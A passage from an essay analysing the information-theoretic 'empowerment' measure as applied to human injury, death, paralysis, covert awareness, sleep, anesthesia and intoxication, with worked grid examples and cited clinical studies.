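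Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues come close to this in a variant of the four-room grid. In one room, the agent jumps to a random neighboring square whatever it does, until it happens to leave. Its one-step empowerment there is zero, although it is alive and will probably regain control. A path-entropy agent is rewarded for the random jumps if β is positive, and it spent more time in the room as β increased. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future spent less time there, because they could not reliably reach food from inside the room. Unlike a sleeper, an agent in this room can still try any action, but the results are random.

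Designers also decide which states count as permanent. Moreno-Bote and colleagues list devastating broken bones and concussions among the terminal states, alongside severe dehydration and low blood sugar. A broken leg may well kill a wild animal, but people often recover from such injuries, and a model that treated them all as terminal would omit that recovery.

Salge and Polani simulate a robot that a safety mechanism switches off when a person comes too close. Within that distance the robot cannot act, and its empowerment is zero, as it would be if the robot were destroyed. They present the result as a map of the robot's score at each position, rather than as a run in which the robot shuts down and restarts. A robot that maximized only its own empowerment would stay outside that distance, and predicting more accurately where the person was heading would help it do so.

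Salge and Polani also compute the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. This score is slightly higher around the edge of the shutdown zone, because the person can either step forward and stop the robot or step back and leave it running. A robot that maximized this score would stay where the person can stop it. But neither score would change if the robot were certain to start again just after the horizon.

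## How injury lowers the score

An injury usually leaves a person with some control, so it can lower empowerment without reducing it to zero. It lowers the score only if the model includes the injury's effects. The dungeon companion ignored wounds until its designers made some of a wounded character's actions fail. Real injuries can leave a person with fewer distinct actions, slow them down, make their actions less reliable or dull their perception of the results. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* argues that a good measure should still apply when a person loses a leg or goes blind. Empowerment does, because the formula stays the same and only the channel changes. A designer can therefore compare a person's empowerment before and after an injury in the same unit.

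### Injuries on a grid

The walker is again on an open square grid, with a horizon of four steps and its final position as the outcome. A healthy walker can reach the 41 cells that are at most four moves away. The table compares this walker with walkers that have different injuries.

| Walker | Distinguishable outcomes | Empowerment in bits | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 41 | 5.36 | 0 |
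| Cannot go west | 25 | 4.64 | 0.71 |
| Moves at half speed | 13 | 3.70 | 1.66 |
| Staggers at the end | Overlapping | 3.17 to 3.61 | 1.75 to 2.19 |
| Perceives only its east–west position | 9 | 3.17 | 2.19 |
| Cannot move | 1 | 0 | 5.36 |

The walker that cannot go west loses the 16 cells west of its start. It keeps the cells directly north and south because it can reach them without moving west. An action adds to the score only through outcomes that the other actions can't produce.

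The slow walker can still move in all four directions but completes only two moves in four steps. It loses more than twice as many bits as the walker that cannot move west, because the reachable area grows roughly with the square of the distance a walker can travel. Halving that distance leaves about a quarter of the area, so the loss approaches 2 bits at long horizons.

The staggering walker can make every move at full speed, but it is equally likely to land on any of five cells: the one it aimed for and the four next to it. It can choose among nine targets whose possible landing places don't overlap, so its score is at least log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The score can't exceed 3.61 bits, because the walker can land on only 61 cells, which limits the uncertainty about the outcome to 5.93 bits, and 2.32 bits of uncertainty remain even when the target is known.

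Healthy movement is noisy too. *Information-theoretic Sensorimotor Foundations of Fitts’ Law* (Trendafilov and Polani, 2019) describes how noise in neural signals affects locating the hand and the target, planning the movement and carrying it out. A tremor adds to this noise. *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control* (Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, 2013) gives the example of a computer user who can press "OK" or "Cancel". The choice gives 1 bit if both buttons work, but only 0.76 bits if pressing "Cancel" has the effect of "OK" one time in ten.

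The last injured walker that can still move can reach every place a healthy one can, but it can't tell how far north or south it is. This lowers its score only if the outcome is defined as the walker's own sensor reading rather than the state of the world. Likewise, blindness would not lower a person's score in a model that includes only their location.

Eyesight also guides action, but the usual calculation ignores this because it assumes the agent fixes its actions in advance. Suppose one of two elevators arrives at random, a light shows which, and a person has time to walk to only one. The outcome is whether the person leaves the floor. Someone who can see the light can leave or stay as they choose, which gives 1 bit. Someone who can't see it catches the elevator only half the time when they try, which gives 0.32 bits. The usual calculation gives both people 0.32 bits, and only a closed-loop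 version, in which the agent can respond to what it sees, gives them different scores.

### What follows from the logarithm

Since log₂(N/2) = log₂ N − 1, halving a person's distinguishable outcomes lowers the score by 1 bit, whatever N was. Going from 1,024 outcomes to 512 reduces it as much as going from two to one, although the second loss leaves the person with no control at all. Losing a fixed number of outcomes lowers the score more when there were few to begin with. Losing 12 cells lowers the healthy walker's score by 0.50 bits and the half-speed walker's by 3.70 bits, to zero.

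The same rule applies to help. Raising one person's possible outcomes from two to four adds 1 bit, while giving 400 more outcomes to someone who already has 1,000 adds only 0.49 bits. An assistant that could help only one of them would choose the person with two outcomes.

Losing a limb does not lower the score if the rest of the body can bring about the same outcomes within the horizon. If the only outcome that counts is whether a button is pressed, a person who can press it with either hand loses no bits when one hand is gone. Losing one of two healthy kidneys may not lower the score either. The spare kidney adds to the score only if the model includes a chance that the other one fails before the horizon ends.

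Pain lowers an empowerment score only if it reduces what a person can do or perceive. Salge and colleagues describe pain as a separate motivation that evolution produced. An animal pulls away from a fire because the burn hurts, without working out the risk of death. The *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* shows how much a score that ignores pain could miss. Of 51 almost completely paralyzed people, 25 reported pain, and most of these had not told clinical staff about it. The pain also affected their sleep and thinking, which could lower their capacity indirectly. An assistant that relied on empowerment would have reason to treat the pain only insofar as it lowered their capacity.

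Equipment can restore bits lost to injury. A walker that cannot move scores zero, but in a wheelchair that goes one cell per step in every direction it scores 5.36 bits again. If a flight of stairs runs along the western side of its cell and the cells to the north and south, the walker can't get to the west and scores 4.64 bits, the same as if it had lost the ability to go west. Adding a ramp can therefore raise the score as much as a cure would, and stealing a wheelchair can lower it as much as breaking the owner's legs.

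### The exchange rate between injury and death

Because death scores zero, the formula implies a rate at which injuries trade against risks of death. Take a person with B bits. By the erasure formula, an immediate risk of death e lowers the expected score to (1 − e)B, while an injury that costs L bits lowers it to B − L. The two are equally bad when

e = L / B

Halving a person's options lowers their score by 1 bit. For a person with B bits, this equals the expected loss from a 1/B risk of death, which is 25% for a person with 4 bits, 10% for 10 bits and 5% for 20 bits. For a person with 1 bit it is 100%, because losing one of two options leaves a score of zero, the same as death.

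The rate also depends on how the designer sets up the calculation. The table gives the equivalent risk of immediate death for each of two injuries on the grid.

| Injury | Final position after 4 steps | Final position after 100 steps | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot go west | 13% | 7% | 14% |
| Moves at half speed | 31% | 14% | 50% |

When the outcome is the final position, a longer horizon raises the healthy walker's score, but the injuries never lower it by much more than 1 and 2 bits respectively, so each loss becomes a smaller share of the score. When the outcome is the whole path, slowness halves the score at any even horizon, because the healthy walker has five choices at every step and the slow walker has five at every second step. For a permanent injury, adding up scores over future time doesn't change these proportional losses if the injury doesn't affect how long the person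 lives and the scores stay constant.

Empowerment counts injury as a finite loss. A scratch lowers the score by few bits, if any, so an assistant using empowerment could accept one for a large enough benefit. This avoids an absurd result of reading Asimov's laws strictly, which Salge and Polani point out would have a robot allow the destruction of every robot on Earth rather than scratch one person.

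But the rate can put far too little weight on survival. Suppose a person has 10 bits, including 1 bit from a voice-controlled lamp that they can turn on or off while doing anything else. Removing the lamp halves their distinguishable outcomes and leaves 9 bits. A 9% risk of death leaves an expected 9.1 bits. An assistant that compared these scores would take the 9% risk rather than remove the lamp. The formula doesn't treat the lamp as trivial, because it counts outcomes without weighting them by how much they matter to the person.

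Survival adds least to the score when the person has little capacity. If an assistant adds up scores across people, the death of someone with 1 bit lowers the total as much as the loss of that lamp. The logarithm leads the assistant to favor people with few options when it gives help, but scoring death as zero leads it to disfavor them when it chooses whom to save.

The formula can also put too much weight on survival. It ranks any life with a positive score above death, however much the person suffers and whatever they have said about wanting to go on living.

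### Measured control and frustration

Trendafilov and Murray-Smith tested whether empowerment corresponds to anything people notice. Twelve volunteers steered a simulated car along a randomly moving road on a phone, using a touch control that could be set to left, neutral or right. Each session lasted two minutes, and the phone beeped whenever the car was off the road. The researchers set the steering's empowerment by adding noise to the car's movement and a delay of ten control steps (about 0.3 seconds).

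| Condition | Noise | Delay | Empowerment in bits | Volunteers who liked it best | Volunteers who liked it least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | No | 1.58 | 9 | 1 |
| Medium | Yes | No | 0.49 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | Yes | Yes | 0.06 | 0 | 7 |

The volunteers made fewer errors and spent less time off the road in the high condition than in the other two. On average, frustration rose and performance fell as empowerment fell. But Trendafilov and Murray-Smith found little difference in performance between the medium and low conditions, although empowerment in the low condition was about an eighth as large. They suggest that people compensated by relying more on what they already knew, and that the drop in empowerment from medium to low was smaller than the drop from high to medium. Measured in bits, it was less than half as large.

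The experiment had only three conditions, which is enough to support a ranking but not a curve. Noise and delay also make steering harder, and any measure of difficulty would reflect that, so the experiment doesn't show that people respond to channel capacity itself. When control got worse, four volunteers reduced their finger movements by nearly 20%, three increased them by 20% or more, and five hardly changed.

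Capacity is also hard to judge from what people do when things go well. In *Skilled motor control implies a low entropy of states* (2021), Catenacci Volpi, Greaves and colleagues studied people balancing inverted pendulums of different lengths and found that skilled control combines varied actions with steady states. Someone watching only the pendulum would see it hardly move, although the person balancing it could let it fall at any moment.

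### Information rates of brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records signals from the brain and turns them into words, cursor movements or clicks. It can replace much of the channel a paralyzed person has lost, and researchers report its speed. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) provide the most extensive record in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. They implanted 256 electrodes in the brain of a 45-year-old man who was paralyzed and barely able to speak because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced nearly two million words and kept a full-time job.

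The table compares his results with figures from two reviews, *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* and *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The typing and speech figures in the last column were converted to bits by assuming that every letter or word is equally likely and is decoded correctly, so they are upper bounds. The figure for his cursor is a measured rate.

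| Interface | Reported speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by attempted hand movement, late-stage ALS | 2 letters a minute | 0.16 |
| Typing with a cursor | 27 characters a minute | 2.1 |
| Cursor of the man with ALS | – | 2.90 |
| Speech, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 words a minute | 13 |
| Speech of the man with ALS, 125,000-word vocabulary | 56 words a minute | 16 |
| Speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 words a minute | 17 |

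The system that produced 78 words a minute has a lower ceiling than the two slower speech systems, because it chooses each word from far fewer alternatives. For comparison, people type on a smartphone at about 36 words a minute and talk at about 160. The speech systems' real rates are well below their ceilings. The man judged 92% of his sentences to be at least mostly correct. The decoder also uses a language model built for ordinary English, so it would probably do badly with words chosen at random.

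Paradromics, an implant company, reports a rate of more than 200 bits per second for its platform. A person can use the full rate only if they can produce enough distinguishable brain signals.

A typing interface can raise a paralyzed person's score above a healthy person's. If the text stays on the screen, the final state includes every letter, so the score grows in proportion to the horizon. Someone who types two letters a minute can produce 20 letters in ten minutes, worth up to 94 bits. A healthy walker who takes 1,000 steps on the open grid in that time, leaving no tracks, scores 20.9 bits for their final position. The difference comes from what each model includes in the final state, and it doesn't mean that the paralyzed person's life is easier.

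These bits also depend on other people. Caregivers spent about 20 minutes each day connecting the man's equipment before he could use it. A model that included this setup would score a failure to connect him as a severe loss, even though his body would be no worse.

### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, are conscious but can't speak or move their arms and legs. In the classic form, they communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Suppose someone with the condition can answer one yes-or-no question every five seconds. Their empowerment over a five-second horizon is 1 bit, but it would be zero in a model that includes only limb movements.

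In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French association for patients with the syndrome. They asked them to rate their well-being from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before the syndrome. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave answers complete enough to analyze.

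Forty-seven people (72%) gave a rating of zero or higher, and their median rating was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4. People were more likely to be in the happier group if they had lived with the syndrome for longer, had recovered some speech, or had little anxiety. The link with time could mean that people adapt or that unhappy patients die sooner.

Bruno and colleagues expect most of the survey's biases to make the ratings too high. The unhappiest patients may not have replied, people who skipped the well-being questions reported more pain, and respondents needed a helper to record their answers. The 72% is therefore a poor estimate for everyone with the syndrome, but it is still good evidence that low capacity need not mean low welfare, because dozens of people with very little control over their bodies rated their lives well above the worst they had known.

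Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed 39 patients for six years. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% of them reported a stable or improved quality of life, and their degree of physical handicap at the start did not correlate with their quality of life at the end. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, report that patients rate their quality of life higher than caregivers and relatives assume.

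The link between happiness and recovered speech suggests that capacity still matters to these patients, and unhappy respondents were more often dissatisfied with their mobility and recreation. But an assistant can't infer from a score of 1 bit that a person's life is going badly, or from a high score that a healthy person is happy.

The survey also bears on the exchange rate between injury and death. In the "standard gamble", a method from health economics, people say what risk of death they would accept to be cured of a condition. Bruno and colleagues question values that come from healthy people, who may assume that life with the syndrome isn't worth living. Empowerment's exchange rate comes from the logarithm and the designer's choice of horizon and outcomes, not from anyone's stated preferences.

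The patients' own wishes do not follow the score either. In the survey, 58% did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and only about half of the happier group wanted it. Four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia wished for it. An assistant that maximized empowerment would try to revive every patient, because even 1 bit is more than the zero bits assigned to death.

### Patients who respond only in a scanner

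Some people with severe brain injuries don't move when asked, but their brains respond to instructions. Doctors call this cognitive motor dissociation. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for it at six centers. They gave patients instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" while recording brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, or electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp. Of 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded in at least one of these tests.

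The tests also miss many people. Of another 112 patients in the study who could follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) showed a response in the tests, which require minutes of sustained attention. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient can't respond. The share of unresponsive patients with a positive result ranged from 2% to 45% across the six centers, partly because the centers recruited different patients and used different methods.

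The score such a patient should get depends on where the channel begins and ends. If actions are visible movements, the score is zero. If actions are patterns of brain activity and a scanner is part of the surroundings, the patient can change what the scan shows. *Consensus on covert awareness* describes a patient who answered yes-or-no questions about his life by imagining either movement or a place. Each reliable answer gives the people reading the scan 1 bit. If the outcome is the patient's own sensor reading, as in the original definition, the score rises only if someone tells the patient what the scan showed.

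An assistant that is unsure whether a patient is aware will compute a score between those of an aware patient and an unaware one. Suppose it assumes a 25% chance that the patient can reliably answer one question through a scanner. If scans of unaware patients always show no response, the erasure formula gives 0.25 bits. If they show "yes" or "no" at random, the assistant can't tell a real answer from a chance one, and the score drops to 0.05 bits.

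Other patients move too slightly for anyone to notice. In *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025) filmed comatose patients while a recording told them to open their eyes, smile or stick out their tongue. Software that tracked individual pores on the face detected responses to the eye-opening command in 30 of 36 patients, while clinicians detected them in 25. On average, the software detected them 4.1 days earlier. These patients already had some control over their faces when an observer relying on the naked eye would have scored them at zero.

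An estimate of mutual information can also be too high, and tends to be when the sample is small, because chance differences look like effects of the person's actions. Tests for covert awareness have a similar problem. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, applied ten published methods to EEG recordings of patients who had received no command. Seven methods called at most 6.9% of the patients positive, but the other three called between 14% and 23% positive. Repeating a test produced more false positives, with one method finding a "response" in 14% of patients after one run and in 63% after seven.

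Gorenshtein and colleagues traced the problem in the method with the most false positives to a statistical test that treated related measurements as independent. Correcting the test reduced false positives in new patients from 22.9% to 0.8%. The corrected test still detected a response in 93% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements.

Both kinds of error matter when an assistant advises on treatment. Bodien and colleagues warn that missing a patient's awareness could affect decisions about withdrawing life support. If an assistant accepted a reading of zero as correct, it would give the patient the same score with or without life support.

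## What the measure says about sleep, anesthesia, intoxication and immobilization

Empowerment measures only what a person's actions can change before the horizon, so a healthy person who sleeps until then scores zero, the same as a dead person. A patient under general anesthesia can score zero for the same reason. Drunkenness and treatments such as traction usually lower the score without reducing it to zero. Poor judgment doesn't affect it.

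### A gap of d steps

Suppose a person can do nothing for the next d steps and then regains full control, with their body and surroundings as they are now. Their empowerment over a horizon of n steps then depends on how much of the horizon is left after the gap:

- If n is at most d, the score is zero.
- If n is greater than d, the score is the one the same person would have now, awake, with a horizon of n − d steps.

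The calculation covers every sequence of n actions, but the first d actions in each have no effect. Sequences that differ only in those actions lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so choosing between them conveys no information. The other n − d actions work normally. If d is at least n, no action has an effect, and the capacity is zero by the same proof as for death.

The table applies this to three walkers on the endless line, with final position as the outcome. One is awake, one will sleep for the next eight steps, and one is dead.

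| Horizon | Awake | Asleep for eight steps | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 4.25 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 12 | 4.64 | 3.17 | 0 |
| 24 | 5.61 | 5.04 | 0 |
| 80 | 7.33 | 7.18 | 0 |

At any horizon up to eight steps, the sleeping walker and the dead walker have the same score. At nine steps, the sleeper can make one move and scores 1.58 bits. At longer horizons, the loss from sleep shrinks, to 0.57 bits at 24 steps and 0.15 bits at 80. If the outcome is the whole path, the sleeper loses 12.7 bits at every horizon of eight steps or more, because it misses eight choices worth 1.58 bits each.

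If each step lasts an hour, the walker sleeps for a night. With one-minute steps, the horizon must be longer than 480 steps to extend past an eight-hour night, which is much longer than the horizons in the simulations described earlier. Even a walker with three actions has about 10²²⁹ sequences of that length. Hour-long steps make the calculation manageable, but they can't represent a choice that takes a minute, such as leaving a burning room.

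Even with a long horizon, a sleeping person may score zero if the outcome is their own sensor reading, because they also have to be awake when the horizon ends. Suppose the walker sleeps for eight hours out of every 24. A 24-hour horizon that starts halfway through one night ends halfway through the next, when the walker perceives nothing. The walker scores zero, although it will be awake for 16 hours in between. If the outcome is the final state of the world, the same walker scores 5.04 bits.

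### Sleepers who can wake up

The gap formula requires the time at which the sleeper will wake, which often depends on what happens around them. Smith, Kistamgari and Splaingard (2020), in *Optimizing smoke alarm signals*, let 150 adults reach a deep stage of sleep, waited five minutes and set off a smoke alarm. They tested each volunteer with four kinds of alarm over two nights. The volunteers, who had practised getting up and leaving the room, woke to 599 of the 600 alarms. The median time was 1 second to wake and 10 seconds to open the bedroom door.

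Once an alarm sounds, the gap is therefore about a second long. If the only outcome counted is whether the sleeper has left the room a minute later, the sleeper scores almost 1 bit. With no alarm, they sleep through the minute and score zero. Because a sleeper can't decide to wake up, being easy to wake raises the score only if the model predicts that something will wake them before the horizon. An assistant that would always wake its owner in a fire therefore adds almost nothing to the owner's score on an ordinary night, when a fire is very unlikely.

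Some sleepers are harder to wake than others. In *Waking effectiveness of alarms (auditory, visual and tactile) for the alcohol impaired*, Bruck, Thomas and Ball (2007) tested 32 adults aged 18 to 26 in deep sleep after they had drunk enough to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.05. At 75 decibels or less, a high-pitched tone like that of many household alarms woke 61.5% of them, while two lower, harsher tones woke 93% to 100%. A strobe light at its lowest setting woke 24%.

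To turn these rates into bits, suppose everyone who wakes can leave, and the outcome again shows only whether they left. Someone who sleeps through the alarm then looks the same as someone who decided to stay. The capacity is 0.42 bits with the high-pitched tone and 0.82 to 1 bit with the lower ones. Bruck and colleagues warn that fewer people would wake at home, where they are not expecting an alarm.

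Changing the alarm can make an even larger difference to a child. In the earlier tests that Smith and colleagues cite, the median child aged 5 to 12 had not woken after five minutes of a high-pitched alarm. A recorded voice or a low tone woke the median child in 4 seconds.

### Responding without waking

Some people can answer questions while asleep, during lucid dreams, in which they know they are dreaming. Lucid dreams occur mainly in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when most of the body's muscles are paralyzed. According to *The new science of sleep*, the muscles that move the eyes are among the few exceptions, so lucid dreamers can signal with agreed patterns of eye movements.

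Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, used such signals to hold short conversations with sleepers. Four laboratories, in the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands, tested 36 people. Before going to sleep, the volunteers learned how to answer with their eyes or facial muscles, but they did not know what the questions would be. A 19-year-old American heard "8 minus 6" during a nap and moved his eyes from left to right twice within three seconds. The experimenters repeated the question, and he answered correctly again.

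Most attempts failed. The volunteers signaled a lucid dream in only 26% of the 57 sessions. During those dreams, the experimenters tried to communicate 158 times, with these results:

- 18.4% of the attempts produced a correct answer.
- 3.2% produced a wrong answer.
- 17.7% produced a signal that the expert raters could not agree on.
- 60.1% produced no response.

All the correct answers came from six people. In 379 further attempts during REM sleep without any sign of lucidity, participants gave one correct answer and one wrong one.

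Türker, Munoz Musat and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli*, found that sleepers don't need to be lucid to respond. They played real and made-up words to 27 people with narcolepsy and 21 healthy volunteers during daytime naps. The volunteers had to smile three times for one kind of word and frown three times for the other, whether they were awake or asleep. Minutes with words alternated with silent minutes, which showed how often the same facial movements happened by chance. The table gives the percentage of trials with a response, then the percentage in the silent minutes.

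| State | Healthy volunteers | People with narcolepsy |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 78.8 / 1.5 | 86.1 / 2.1 |
| Lightest sleep (N1) | 22.2 / 1.5 | 64.2 / 1.7 |
| Intermediate sleep (N2) | 4.7 / 1.9 | 20.3 / 2.2 |
| Deep sleep (N3) | 0.2 / 0.9 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| REM sleep, not lucid | 6.5 / 2.2 | 34.2 / 1.4 |
| REM sleep, lucid | – | 52.7 / 6.0 |

When healthy volunteers responded in the two lighter stages of sleep, their median accuracy was about 84%, compared with 94% when they were awake, so their responses carried some information about which kind of word they had heard. If a missing response carries no information and both kinds of mistake are equally common, the information is roughly 0.54 bits per word when awake, 0.08 bits in the lightest sleep and 0.02 bits in intermediate sleep. In deep sleep, they responded no more often than expected by chance.

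These figures measure how an experimenter's words affect a sleeper's muscles, whereas empowerment measures how the sleeper's actions affect the world. A sleeper who doesn't respond may still have been able to smile, since they may not have heard the word. But someone who smiles for one word and frowns for another can evidently make both movements and choose between them. At those moments the sleeper has a channel to the outside world that carries up to 1 bit. Türker and colleagues found that responses were more likely when brain activity just before the word showed signs of a more alert state, so the channel seems to open only briefly.

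As with the patient on a ventilator, the model has to include the brain as well as the nerves and muscles. Otherwise it would give the full waking score to anyone in non-REM sleep, because their muscles still work. The model also needs a rule for which actions a sleeping brain can start by itself, and the experiments suggest that this varies from minute to minute.

A sleeper who scores zero may still be having experiences. For *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers woke healthy men from sleep and from unresponsive states under two anesthetic drugs, then interviewed them immediately. Most described experiences from while they were unresponsive. A lucid dreamer may even choose what happens next in the dream, but this choice doesn't increase empowerment as originally defined, because its effect doesn't pass through the outside world and back to the dreamer's senses.

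### Anesthesia and paralysis

General anesthesia can remove a patient's control in two ways. Anesthetic drugs act on the brain and are meant to make the patient unconscious. For many operations, doctors also give a neuromuscular blocker, which paralyzes the muscles but doesn't make the patient unconscious. Either drug can reduce the patient's capacity to zero, so a paralyzed patient who is awake and trying to move scores the same as one who is unconscious.

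Anesthetists can tell these patients apart with the isolated forearm technique. Before giving the blocker, the anesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm to stop blood from reaching the forearm. The blocker then paralyzes the rest of the body but not that hand, and the anesthetist asks the patient to move it. A patient who moves it is at least partly aware of their surroundings, a state researchers call connected consciousness.

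The rate of responses varies a good deal between studies:

| Study | Patients | Responded |
|---|---|---|
| Review of 22 studies, at any point before the end of surgery | 1,131 | 34.8% |
| Routine practice at six sites, after insertion of a breathing tube | 260 | 4.6% |
| Patients aged 18 to 40, after insertion of a breathing tube | 338 | About 10% |

The review is *Isolated forearm technique* by Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018). Its figure is probably too high for ordinary surgery. Many of the studies used light anesthesia, only seven were randomized trials, and Linassi and colleagues rated the overall quality as low. The figure for routine practice comes from *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), which calls its result a conservative estimate. The University of Sydney (2022) reported the result for younger patients.

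Some patients used the free hand to report pain. In the routine-practice study, 5 of the 12 patients who responded squeezed a second time to signal pain, and nearly half of the younger patients who responded also confirmed that they had pain. Nobody in either study remembered the commands after surgery. In the studies in Linassi and colleagues' review that checked for memories of the operation, 30 of 485 patients had them.

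A patient who can either squeeze or not squeeze has a capacity of 1 bit. The cuff adds that bit without changing the patient's brain. If an anesthetist deflated the cuff while the blocker was still circulating, the score could drop back to zero even though the patient was just as aware.

As with patients who respond only in a scanner, an assistant that doesn't know whether a particular patient can respond would compute a lower score, because a still hand may belong to a patient who can't move it. The capacity is about 0.02 bits if 4.6% of patients can respond, and 0.21 bits if 34.8% can.

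The score here also depends on the choice of outcome. A squeeze can change the state of the world by leading the anesthetist to give more of the drug. But if the outcome is what the patient remembers the next day, the squeeze usually has no effect and the score is zero.

Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, notes that patients with a free forearm move their fingers on command but rarely move them otherwise, even during surgery. Capacity assumes that the patient could use the hand at any time to convey anything. If patients under light anesthesia can act only when prompted, the 1 bit exists only while someone is asking. Pandit also notes that lightly anesthetized patients who have had no blocker sometimes move when the surgeon cuts, but none has been reported to respond to a command. Their muscles are free, but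 their movements may be reflexes they don't control.

Being awake but unable to move can be much worse for a patient than being unconscious. Pandit cites a British national audit in which accidental awareness occurred in about 1 in 8,000 anesthetics with a neuromuscular blocker and 1 in 136,000 without one. Only patients who had received a blocker suffered psychological trauma afterwards, and they found the paralysis more distressing than any pain. A patient who is aware but paralyzed gets the same empowerment score as one who feels nothing, because both have a capacity of zero. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* separates three properties that doctors often treat as one: having any experience at all, experiencing one's surroundings, and reacting visibly. Of these, capacity depends most directly on reacting visibly.

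### Drunkenness and impaired judgment

Alcohol can lower empowerment by making actions less reliable. Suppose a person stands in front of two buttons, one for each of two elevators. When sober, they hit whichever button they aim for, which gives 1 bit. When drunk, they hit the wrong button 11% of the time, and the capacity drops to half a bit, as it did with the loose contact in the lamp switch. If they hit the wrong button 25% of the time, 0.19 bits remain.

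Now suppose the person's hand is steady but their thinking is muddled. 11% of the time, they misremember which elevator they need and deliberately press the wrong button. They end up in the wrong elevator as often as before, yet their capacity is still 1 bit, because each button reliably calls its own elevator. The calculation ignores everything that happens before the action, including this error. Salge and colleagues explicitly assume that whatever chooses the action "is free to act". Closed-loop versions don't solve the problem, because they assume that the person reacts to events in the best possible way for conveying information.

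Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a quantity that does respond to such mistakes. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and the outcome, or how much an observer could learn from the outcome about what the person wanted. They prove that it can't exceed effective empowerment, which is the information that passes from the person's actual choices to the outcome, and that effective empowerment can't exceed empowerment. The table compares these quantities for five people at the buttons, each equally likely to want either elevator.

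| Person | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal revelation | Gets the right elevator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Hand slips 11% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 89% |
| Chooses wrongly 11% of the time | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 89% |
| Always presses the left button | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Always mixes up the buttons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Empowerment detects only the slipping hand. Effective empowerment also detects the person who presses the same button whatever they want, but it misses the person who sometimes chooses wrongly, because that person's choices still vary and still work. Goal revelation misses the person who gets the wrong elevator every time, because an observer who knew about the mix-up could work out exactly what that person wanted. Only the chance of success detects all four problems.

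Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared empowerment, goal revelation and their measure of goal attainment in randomly generated one-step worlds. The scores tended to rise and fall together, but the same state scored best only about half the time. A high empowerment score is therefore weak evidence that a confused person can get what they want.

The measure that Heitzig and Potham propose starts from the chance of success and includes a model of the person's mistakes. In one version of that model, a parameter β sets how strongly people favor the action that serves their goal. With k options that each lead to a different result, the chance of choosing the right one is

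e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Heitzig and Potham show that their score is highest when the number of options, k, is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), where ζ sets how much weight the score gives to reliable success. They suggest ζ = 2. For someone with β = 3, the best number of options is about 19. If alcohol reduced β to 1, the best number would be about 2, because more options would lead to too many wrong choices. Empowerment would keep rising with the number of options whether the person was sober or drunk. With 19 options it would be log₂ 19, or 4.25 bits, in both states, although the person would choose correctly 53% of the time when sober and only 13% when drunk.

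Asking for confirmation works in a similar way. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time. An assistant asks them to confirm each order once, acts if the two answers match, and starts again if they don't. If the mistakes are independent, the person eventually gets what they wanted 98.8% of the time instead of 90%. Heitzig and Potham's measure favors this check if the person is patient enough. They point out that an assistant maximizing channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because channel capacity doesn't account for human mistakes.

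The same limitation applies to any condition that affects decisions but not the body, such as delirium, panic or extreme tiredness. A designer could account for these conditions by treating the person's goal as the input and the faulty decision as part of the channel. The person who chooses wrongly 11% of the time would then score half a bit. But the person who always mixes up the buttons would still score 1 bit, and the designer would need a model of how each person turns goals into actions, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

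### Casts, traction and sedation

Doctors sometimes restrict a patient's movement to help them recover. A cast holds one limb still, traction keeps a patient in bed while weights pull on a broken bone, and deep sedation can stop a patient from doing anything while a ventilator breathes for them. These treatments differ in how much control they remove and how long they last.

Suppose each day a healthy person can go to any of 16 places, do any of 8 things with their hands and send any of 8 messages. The three choices are independent, so they give 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 bits. A person with a leg cast can still reach 8 of the places on crutches. A patient in traction can't leave their bed but can still use their hands and send messages. A deeply sedated patient can't make any of the three choices. The table assumes that the cast and traction each last six weeks and that sedation lasts three days.

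| Treatment | Daily score | Bits lost per day | Days | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg cast | 9 | 1 | 42 | 42 |
| Traction | 6 | 4 | 42 | 168 |
| Deep sedation | 0 | 10 | 3 | 30 |

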